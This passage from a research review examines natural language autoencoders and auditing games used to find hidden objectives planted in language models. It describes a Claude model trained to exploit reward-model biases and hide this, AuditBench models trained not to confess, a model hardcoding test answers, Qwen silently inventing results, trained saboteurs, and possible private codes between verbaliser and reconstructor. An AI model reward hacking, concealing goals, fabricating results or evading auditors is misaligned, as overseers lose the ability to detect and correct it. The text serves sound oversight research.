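One of their examples shows how a false claim might help the reconstructor. The text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description included the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but "Gellell" and "Ellzell" resemble "Grizzell", and a reconstructor could learn to use the resemblance.

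Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. The share of unsupported claims rose with the FVE, which conflicts with the Claude result, where the share stayed flat. The models, judges and definitions all differed, so it isn't clear which of them explains the conflict.

### Whether the reconstructor can tell true claims from false ones

If the reconstructor relied mainly on true claims, it could be used to detect false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones, which suggests that training can reward a false claim for being close to the subject. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers call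 the reconstructor only a weak verifier of individual claims.

Šekrst and Geld argue that this order is expected if the reconstructor responds to closeness rather than truth, since true claims are on average the closest. Their reading fits the data well. It also explains why the false claims did not disappear with training, although one might have expected them to from the deletion results alone.

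Repetition was a more useful guide. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of a text, claims that appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true, and they trust such claims more when auditing a model. But as with repeated answers from an activation oracle, the verbaliser may only have made the same wrong guess each time.

Two experiments on Qwen2.5-7B replaced claims instead of deleting them. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed single claims to false alternatives and measured

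$$\Delta(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c}),$$

where $z$ is the description, $z_{\neg c}$ is the same description with claim $c$ changed, and $\tilde r$ is the quality of the reconstruction, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original descriptions scored 0.84. If changing "Tuesday" to "Friday" lowered the score to 0.83, $\Delta$ would be 0.01, and the reconstruction would hardly depend on the day.

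Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% had a $\Delta$ above 0.05. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Many of the details may also be missing from the activation itself, in which case the verbaliser fills them in without evidence. A simple classifier trained on the activations recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general subject.

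Denamganaï had another model change one claim in a description, for example from trademark compliance to copyright compliance. The reconstructor then scored both versions against the real activation. The original scored better 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but with only 35 conversations the difference could be chance. On average, a false claim of this kind increased the angle between the rebuilt and real activations by 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it more, by 1.78 degrees.

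This test assumes that the original description is true, which is doubtful for a Qwen NLA. If the conversation was not about trademarks either, the test compared two false claims, and even a reconstructor that reliably favored true claims over false ones would be expected to score near 50%. Dingeto's result does not need this assumption, because it measures only whether the reconstruction depends on a claim.

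### Tests for a hidden code

The verbaliser and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code in which the choice or order of words carries information that a reader cannot see. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, which should disrupt a code that depended on particular words. The FVE fell only slightly, and the gap between the original and altered descriptions did not grow during training. The FVE fell much more when they removed contradictions or condensed a description to two or three sentences, but those changes also remove ordinary information.

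Denamganaï's results for Qwen are similar. Denamganaï measures damage as the shift in the rebuilt activation, as a percentage of the shift caused by substituting a description of a different activation. Paraphrasing by an outside model typically caused 2.1% damage, and shuffling the words caused 15.2%. Word order also carries ordinary meaning, so the damage from shuffling is not good evidence of a code. However, about 5% of the paraphrases caused more than 25% damage, and nothing in their text showed which ones would.

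These tests can detect a code that depends on the wording of an explanation, but not one that depends on its meaning. If the verbaliser always wrote "odd" for "even", the French translation would have the same error, and the reconstructor would decode it just as well. A better test is to replace the reconstructor with one that has never seen the verbaliser's descriptions.

Dingeto did this with small models and template-based stories whose facts were all known. In all five runs of standard training, the pair developed false statements that the reconstruction depended on. With an independent reconstructor, the share of these coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. The experiment used artificial data and does not show that Claude's NLAs have such codes. But Anthropic's tests changed the descriptions but kept the same reconstructor,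 so they would not have exposed one.

### Starting from false summaries

A verbaliser learns to write from another model's summaries, so reconstruction training would need to correct any errors in them. Lek and colleagues cite a July 2026 experiment in which researchers deliberately corrupted the summaries to test this. The researchers used Anthropic's public code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and had Claude write the summaries.

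In one run, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbaliser reliably added this sentence to its descriptions. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, or 12% of that stage. The descriptions had a limit of 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation uses up space without helping the reconstructor. In another run, Claude used metaphors to express a love of Carthage in the summaries. After 100 steps, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did.

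Training can therefore remove an irrelevant opinion that the summaries introduced. It was much less effective against false statements that changed with the text. In the main experiment, Claude had to write summaries in which every statement was false but related to the passage. Given an advertisement for a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

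Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the NLAs' claims with 1,000 new texts, giving partial credit for claims that were partly right. The researchers called a claim "plausible" if it was true of the text, because they could not know what was true of Qwen's computation.

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
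| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from deliberately false summaries ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the normal NLA, with an FVE of 0.68 compared with 0.70, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Nobody could have told from these scores alone which NLA had started from false summaries. Training also lowered the normal NLA's truthfulness from 21% to 7.6%, consistent with the rise in unsupported claims that Lek and colleagues found.

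### How false descriptions can reconstruct well

The researchers suggest two causes. The first is that a few true statements account for most of the reconstruction's accuracy. The last paragraph of a description usually covers the final token of the text, and Claude tended to quote the ending correctly even when told to make everything false. In earlier experiments, removing this paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two had almost no effect. An NLA trained on summaries containing only the last paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67.

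If this holds for larger models, it is a serious problem for auditors. They mostly read descriptions for themes and motives, but the reconstruction score may depend largely on a paragraph about the last word or two.

The other suggested cause is that the false claims follow a pattern the reconstructor can learn. One test passage described exercises with resistance from a partner and broke off at "exer". Both NLAs' explanations mentioned exercise and rehabilitation and quoted "exer", but were wrong about nearly everything else. The false claims might also carry traces of the passage that no reader would notice, much as number sequences have passed a preference for an animal from one model to another.

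The two causes are compatible, and a later run supports both. The researchers trained a verbaliser to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead of summarising it. It was bad at this, and after reinforcement learning it invented passages that often had the right general subject and last word. Its FVE was again 0.67. The researchers call this a quick experiment and are not very confident in it.

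Qwen2.5-7B is small and dated, and the researchers trained on 20,000 documents, while Anthropic's configuration used 100,000. Larger models may well do better. The Opus 4.6 NLA made far more true claims than the Qwen one, even about details, despite its lower FVE of 0.61. Among the released NLAs that Lek and colleagues checked, the two with the largest target models made the fewest unsupported claims. No one has published the same experiment on a Claude model, so it is unknown how much of the Claude NLAs' accuracy comes from their good summaries.

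### Changing what training rewards

The standard reward can also ignore a true and useful statement. Lek and colleagues show that when all activations have length 1, the lowest average loss that a reconstructor can reach for a description $z$ is

$$2 - 2\|\mu(z)\|,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, pointing up, down, left and right. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of them, but left and right cancel out, so their average is zero. The loss is 2, exactly as it would be with no description.

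Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "up" or "right", the word "horizontal" now helps the reconstructor choose between them. Compared with their standard NLAs, the share of unsupported claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus. The descriptions were about as useful on other tests, but most of their claims were still unsupported.

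A more direct approach is to reward claims that match the source text. *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* reports that this made the descriptions of Qwen 3.6-27B more truthful and kept the information needed for reconstruction. The reward counted only exact matches, and it can't be used for claims about a model's plans, since there is no text to match them against. Lek and colleagues also warn that training on the source text could push a verbaliser towards claims it can't read from the activation.

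### What a high score certifies within one model family

For the Claude NLAs, a high FVE shows that the descriptions carry a lot of information about the activations in a form that one particular reconstructor can use, but not that any single claim in them is true. Both modules started as copies of the target, so if Claude treats two situations as the same, the verbaliser may name the wrong one and the reconstructor may still rebuild the right activation.

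The explanations also depend on the warm start, where the verbaliser learned from Opus 4.5's guesses how to write about thoughts. The Carthage runs suggest that training would remove such language if it didn't help the reconstructor. Any that remains is probably useful, but the run with false summaries shows that useful language need not be true.

Šekrst and Geld propose treating the rate of false claims about the input text as a minimum error rate for claims about the model's reasoning. This is a sensible precaution, but nobody has shown that the error rate for reasoning is at least that high. Denamganaï points out that an intention might be easier or harder to read from an activation than a detail of the input text.

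They also recommend testing a claim about purpose by editing it and steering the target accordingly, as Anthropic did with the reward for even numbers. If the target's behaviour changes as the claim predicts, the evidence no longer depends on the reconstruction score. However, small edits may not give a usable steering direction. In Denamganaï's experiments, the rebuilt activation was already about 22 degrees from the real one, and changing one token moved it by only 1.6 degrees.

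Even a successful intervention can leave it unclear whether a claim describes an internal state correctly. Šekrst and Geld accept that Anthropic's three manipulations of evaluation awareness show that some internal state differs between tests and real use. But they object that this state could represent an artificial-looking prompt or the format of a benchmark rather than a belief that Claude is being tested. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need realistic prompts that Claude has reason to think are tests, and artificial-looking prompts that it has reason to think are real use.

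## A Claude agent audits a Claude model with a planted objective

Nobody knows what Opus 4.6 believed during the blackmail test, so nobody can be sure that the verbaliser described it correctly. Audits in general have this problem, because an auditor who finds no hidden goal may have missed one. To test an auditor, researchers can plant a fault in a model and see whether the auditor finds it without being told what it is. They call this an auditing game.

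A human auditor can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh every time. Researchers can therefore run the agent repeatedly with and without a tool and compare the success rates. In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a game to test whether the NLA helps an agent find a hidden objective.

### A model that exploits reward models

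The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues. The planted objective concerns reward models. When developers train a chatbot, people rate some of its answers, and a reward model learns to predict the ratings so it can score far more answers than people could. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot can learn to exploit them by giving answers that score well but people do not like.

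The researchers trained the target in two stages. The text for the first stage included invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford study, which lists 52 biases that all reward models share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others are dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. In the second stage, they trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

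*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one account of the fictional study, in which a "Dr. Elizabeth Thompson" and her team examine over 500 reward models from 20 companies. A follow-up study finds that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that training errors might affect a chatbot's behaviour, so in the story, hiding the objective is itself a way to score well.

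The finished model puts chocolate in recipes, adds requests for tips and breaks coding conventions. An auditor wins the game only by finding the common cause of these habits, which is that the model has learned about the biases of reward models and exploits them. Three of the four human teams that played the original game found the objective.

### The first auditing agents

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same game to an AI agent that could chat with the target, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the agent used these tools to guess that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed the guess in conversation.

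The agent won the auditing game 13% of the time. It often fixated on its first ideas, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. They had used this same game to develop the agent, so it may do worse on other models.

These agents could succeed with an SAE whose training data included the invented documents, but they failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the successful SAEs may have worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating training data. Such a search would be of little use if the data behind a fault were rare, or if no particular documents had caused it.

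### The set-up in 2026

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both an NLA and an SAE on general text without the invented documents. The agent's main tools were the NLA, the SAE, a search of the target's training data and conversation with the target. The researchers ran the agent with different combinations of these tools. Each run ended when the agent submitted a report on the root cause of the target's behaviour and the habits that followed from it.

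Claude models did all of the following jobs.

| Job | Model |
|---|---|
| Target | Claude 3.5 Haiku, retrained to have the hidden objective |
| Verbaliser and reconstructor | Copies of this target, trained further |
| Writer of the warm-start summaries | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Auditor | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Grader of the reports | Claude Opus 4.6 |

Two things came from outside the model family. One was the correct answer, which the researchers knew because they had planted it. The other was a set of 22 reports that two of the researchers graded by hand.

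They chose Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the paper that describes the game. An auditor with that knowledge might have named the objective from memory, as Claude had named the parts of a published circuit. The results suggest the choice worked, since Sonnet almost never found the objective without either the NLA or training data.

Anthropic reports that the auditor, without access to training data, succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with the NLA and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

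The NLA clearly helped, but the auditor still failed in more than five runs out of six. Repeating the audit would only partly solve this. If each run has a 13% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

$$1 - 0.87^{10} \approx 75\%.$$

But on average nearly nine of the ten reports would miss the objective. Researchers running a game can pick out the correct report because they know the objective, whereas in a real audit someone would have to test each report's explanation against the model.

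### From a chocolate recipe to a report

In a typical successful run without training data, the agent chats with the target until it shows one of its habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe. The agent then runs the NLA across the response. Some of the descriptions label the habit as one of the "known reward model biases" or something similar, most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. The agent reports this as the common cause of the habits.

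The SAE had features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but the agent's reports cited no feature for reward-model bias in general. The NLA helped the agent connect a habit it had already seen to the idea behind it, but did not significantly increase the number of habits the agent found.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes another experiment, in which SAEs did reveal planted objectives. It used Mistral and Qwen models trained to pursue objectives such as promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The researchers trained the SAEs on transcripts in which the models were pursuing these objectives, then ranked the features by how much more active they were on those transcripts than on control transcripts. The correct feature came first in all six runs. However, an auditor who has such transcripts already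 knows where the fault appears.

### When the auditor can search the training data

When the agent had access to all of the target's training data, it again did better with the NLA than without it, and the SAE again did not help. But the agent did best when it could search only the first-stage data, which contained the invented documents. There, it often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. The NLA gave no further benefit in this setting, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it as almost a distraction.

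The agent did worse with more data because it seemed to assume that misalignment comes from the later stages of training. When it had data from those stages, it mostly searched there. So when the agent had all the data, some of the NLA's benefit may have come from correcting a poor search strategy. An auditor that searched the first-stage data by default might gain much less from the NLA.

### Whose knowledge the verbaliser reported

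The NLA's training text did not mention the Oxford study, but the verbaliser was initialised from a model that had already learned about it. As with the dish from Spain, the verbaliser might detect only a chocolate recipe in the activation and add the reward-model explanation from what the starting model had learned.

This hardly matters for winning the game, because the verbaliser could only have learned about the study from the target's weights, so the target has the knowledge too either way. It would matter if an auditor claimed that the target was thinking about reward models while it wrote the recipe. That claim has some separate support, because Lindsey and colleagues had often found features for reward-model bias active in this model at the same token, the one that opens the assistant's turn.

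This verbaliser could report a secret it shared with the target, whereas the oracles that Bersia and Gaintseva trained on models with the same secret word often missed that word. One possible reason is that the target represents reward-model bias more strongly at some tokens than at others, so training can reward the verbaliser for mentioning the bias.

The result depended on the choice of layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the target model because Lindsey and colleagues had found a feature for reward-model bias there. Explanations from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model, the position used in the main Claude experiments, often mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown fault would not have known which layer to choose, so the success rate of 12% to 15% depended partly on earlier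 research on the same fault.

A verbaliser that reads many layers at once might not need this help. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built one for Qwen3-8B that receives activations from 28 layers. It did about as well as the standard version on most tests, and better on six models with secret words that were easier to detect in early layers.

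### A rubric that accepts evidence from inside the model

Opus 4.6 graded every report against a fixed rubric. To win, a report had to establish that the target had learned of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. It could do this by naming the Oxford study, citing training data that describe the biases, or showing that the target internally labels its own behaviour as reward-model bias.

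Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with the rubric of Bricken and colleagues. They found that it gave too little credit to reports based on the model's internals, so they added the last option, which accepts such evidence. Two of them then graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until Opus 4.6 agreed with their judgements. They then applied it unchanged to all runs.

The change is reasonable, because an agent without training data cannot cite any. But it mainly benefits agents with an NLA, since an agent that can only chat has no internal evidence to offer and the SAE did not reveal the general concept. The gap between the two success rates therefore depends partly on what the researchers counted as evidence, which they decided after seeing which reports had lost marks under the old rubric. Grading all the reports under both rubrics would show how much this decision mattered.

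Under the new clause, a verbaliser's description also counts as evidence about the target. This is safe in the game because the researchers know that the target has the objective. In an audit of an ordinary model, the same description would only be a lead to investigate, because many of a verbaliser's specific claims are false.

The agreement on 22 reports is weak evidence of how accurately Opus 4.6 graded the others, because the researchers had tuned the rubric on those 22. A grader from another developer would be a useful check. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) made a similar comparison for benchmark audits, using models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to judge whether an audit had found 24 known problems. The models counted 20, 19 and 17 exact matches, respectively, but each counted 23 or 24 when partial matches were included. Strict verdicts depended more on the judge, and the auditing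 game uses a strict verdict, since a report either wins or doesn't. Still, differences of this size would not eliminate the gap between 12% and 3%.

### How far the result applies to faults that nobody planted

Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and says it interprets the results cautiously. One reason for caution is that the invented documents gave the objective a name and a detailed description. The verbaliser could write about "known reward model biases" because the target had trained on text about them. A fault that arises by accident may have no such description in the training data. The language switching in Opus 4.6 is better evidence about accidental faults, because nobody planted it and the NLA still helped researchers find the cause. However, it is a single case, and the fault was visible from the start.

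Sheshadri and colleagues measured how much the method of planting a behaviour matters. They trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and half from conversations that demonstrated it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model and could submit ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

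Across all its tools, Haiku succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the models trained on documents with the milder concealment training. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits of the models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment training. On those models, no tool improved on ordinary chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. The Claude 3.5 Haiku model organism learned about its objective from documents and was then trained to act on it, so the results of auditing it may not apply to a model that learned a fault from examples alone.

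The most successful tools in AuditBench did not examine the model's internals. With ordinary chat, 35.5% of audits succeeded. This rose to 58.0% when a second model wrote many plain-text openings for the target to continue, without the usual chat format. SAEs gave little benefit overall, though they helped in particular cases. In one group of models that learned from documents, the agent recognised an opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs without an SAE, 8 of 16 with one, and 14 of 16 with activation oracles.

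Sometimes a tool revealed a useful clue that the agent failed to follow up on. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A low success rate can therefore reflect the auditor's skill as well as the quality of the explanations.

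A planted fault may also be unusually easy or hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow retraining changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activations, which may make the fault easier to find than one that developed gradually. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that careless training can have the opposite effect. They used the logit lens, which reads an activation as a guess at the next word, to test 19 small OLMo models with planted habits. The closer a model's general knowledge was to the original's, the more clearly the logit lens revealed its habit (a correlation of 0.76), so testing a tool on a damaged model can underestimate how well the tool works.

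Some models rarely show the behaviour planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen did. Only seven passed. An auditor who misses a behaviour that the model rarely shows has not necessarily done a bad job.

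Testing an auditor only on faulty models also doesn't measure how often it would accuse a sound one, so a test should include both. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and did not flag two benign models. That is encouraging, but five models are very few, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide.

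### Faults that researchers provoke but do not train

Another approach is to provoke a fault in an ordinary model and establish by experiment what caused it. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a series of 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. If Qwen got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the mark from that question and checked whether its answer changed. A judge then tried to tell from the verbaliser's description whether the mark had misled Qwen. The judge's conclusion can be checked against Qwen's behaviour, and nobody had to train the fault into the model.

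The researchers also gave Qwen clerical tasks it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it made up a result without saying so. Some of the verbaliser's descriptions mentioned "mock license records" or fake audit results, which suggests that Qwen's activations represented the result as invented. However, the scores varied so much between training runs that they did not use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

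All the tracked scores rose during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, the score for detecting the influence of the misleading mark stopped improving. Scores for identifying a text's historical period and for naming a method that Qwen might have used on a maths problem fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. The NLA with the best reconstruction may therefore not be the most useful one for an audit.

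Bazzani and Mossing suggest that some information may be missing from the activations, while other information is present but contributes too little to the reconstruction for the verbaliser to mention it. Auditors would need another source of evidence for the missing information, but a different training reward could help the verbaliser mention the information that is present.

### Auditors from other developers

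None of these results show whether Claude is better or worse than other models at auditing a Claude model. To find out, researchers would have to keep the target, tools and grader the same and change only the auditor. AuditBench does not make this comparison, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is its only auditor. Its targets are Llama models, but Claude models wrote the conversations and documents used to train the hidden behaviours into them. If Claude tends to describe or demonstrate a behaviour in a particular way, another Claude model might recognise that behaviour more easily.

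Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, agent and evaluation code, so other researchers could repeat the audits with GPT or Gemini as the auditor. The same substitution would be technically simple in Anthropic's game, because the auditor and grader work only with text and could be models from any developer. A verbaliser unrelated to the target, however, would have to learn to read the target's activations.

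## Shared errors, family bias and deliberate mislabelling

Replacing the Claude auditor or grader in Anthropic's game with a model from another developer would make the test more independent only if the new model made different mistakes. A Claude explainer could mislead people auditing Claude because it makes the same mistakes as the target, favours its own family, or deliberately misdescribes the target. A check that catches one of these failures can miss the others. Most of the evidence comes from models that answer questions or judge text rather than explain activations.

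### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Sharing a developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 in the larger set. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they had different developers and designs.

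Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so a fair measure of similarity has to allow for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + \frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{k-1},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ would agree, and $k$ is the number of options. (The full version uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.) If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.64 + 0.04/3$, or about 0.65. If they agree on 75% of the questions, $\kappa$ is about 0.28. Across 130 models, this measure rose with accuracy, although Goel and colleagues compared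 each model only with similarly accurate ones from other developers.

They also had nine models mark free-text answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41% against 51%).

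Shared errors can make a judge model appear to favour its own family even when it has no such preference. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer as the model it is grading marks that answer as right. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own developer.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much evidence as

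$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to several panels that had to pick the better of two responses. The table covers the same 400 pairs for every panel.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
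| Small open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six frontier models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Frontier and open-weight models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Together, the GPT, Claude and Grok models provide only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges, even though they come from three companies. Pairs of frontier models from different developers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as pairs of Gemini models (0.40). A GPT grader may therefore catch fewer of a Claude auditor's mistakes than one would expect from a different developer's model.

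Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, similarly found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges when deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine models agreed, their verdict differed from the majority of 100 human annotators 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, since Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people were divided.

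These experiments do not measure whether an explainer shares the mistakes of its target, the model whose activations it describes. Researchers could test this by training a target to confuse two concepts and checking whether a copy of it confuses them in its descriptions more often than an equally accurate unrelated explainer does. In an audit, agreement among several models would be a poor check for such a mistake. New measurements of the target's activations on texts that involve only one of the two concepts would be a better check.

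### Whether judges favour their own family

In an audit, family bias could lead a scorer to give too much credit to an explanation from a model in its own family, or an auditor to be too lenient towards a target from its own family. Nearly all the research is on bias in scorers, and most of it uses ordinary answers to users' questions.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models compare answers from all four families, with each pair shown in both orders. To separate bias from quality, they compared how different judges rated the same family. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three, a gap of 7.6 percentage points. The gaps ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. These gaps remained when the researchers used human ratings to control for quality.

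Familiarity seems to explain part of the family bias. On average, a judge gave each token of a related model's answer about twice the probability it gave tokens of other answers. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%, though they do not claim that familiarity causes the bias. Answer order was a larger problem, since swapping the answers changed the verdict for 55.4% of pairs.

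Other results are mixed. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while Qwen was 2.8 points harsher on its own family than the other judges were. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that Claude and GPT judges tended to favour their own families, but that some weaker Claude models showed almost no preference for their own answers and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

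Hiding the author's identity can reduce a judge's preference for its own work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed writing style from the task by having ten models judge sets of story constraints chosen from a shared list. When the judges didn't know who had chosen a set, their preference for their own choices disappeared. Scores rose when a set was labelled as the judge's own and fell when it was labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true.

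Blinding may not be enough for longer explanations, because a judge can still find a related model's style familiar. A Claude verbaliser writes several paragraphs in a recognisable format, whereas a feature label is only a few words long. Before the judge sees the explanations, an auditor could have an unrelated model rewrite them in a common style and check that their claims have not changed.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had agents based on four models explain 163 components of 84 small transformers. The transformers' circuits come from known programs, so each component's role was known in advance. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the explanations. Gemini's explanations scored 0.59 out of 1, Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.58 and GPT-5.4's 0.46. These results do not show whether either judge favoured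 its own family, because each score is based on the lower of the two judges' marks.

The experiment made bias less likely to affect the results. The judges could compare each explanation with the correct answer, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two judges' scores, so neither judge could raise the score of a model from its own family above what the other gave it. Two people who did not know which model had written which explanation also rated a sample, and the model judges' scores agreed substantially with theirs. An auditor of a frontier model, however, usually has no correct answer to give the judge.

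The experiment also could not detect leniency towards a target, because none of the judges was related to the small transformers. Researchers could test for leniency by giving an auditor the same evidence several times, sometimes naming the target as Claude and sometimes as another model. If the verdict depends on the name, the auditor is biased. Auditors related and unrelated to the target should also examine both faulty and sound models, because a lenient auditor would miss more faults in its relatives without necessarily making more false accusations elsewhere.

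### How a trait can pass between copies

An explainer that starts without a target's fault might still acquire it during training. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output doesn't mention the trait. For example, a student model picked up its teacher's animal preferences from number sequences the teacher had generated.

Alex Cloud and colleagues, who ran the original experiments, suggest that training a student to match its teacher's output also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's in other respects, if both started from the same weights. Tang and colleagues' results for Pythia fit this account, although the team also found weaker transfer between unrelated models. When the teacher and student had the same starting weights but had seen their training data in a different order, 47% of students ended above every control,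 and the median gain among those students was 6 percentage points. When the teacher and student shared the data order but not the starting weights, the figures were 16% and 1.9 points. The pattern was less clear in OLMo models.

The relationship between student and teacher mattered less in a second kind of training, where the student wrote the text and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token. Traits again passed between models with different starting weights, but this time identical models had no consistent advantage. An unrelated explainer could therefore also acquire a trait by training on another model's probabilities.

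The effect can be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, fine-tuned Qwen on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With the best setting, Qwen mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when its default system prompt was present, as it had been during training. Without that prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. However, Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA is not always necessary.

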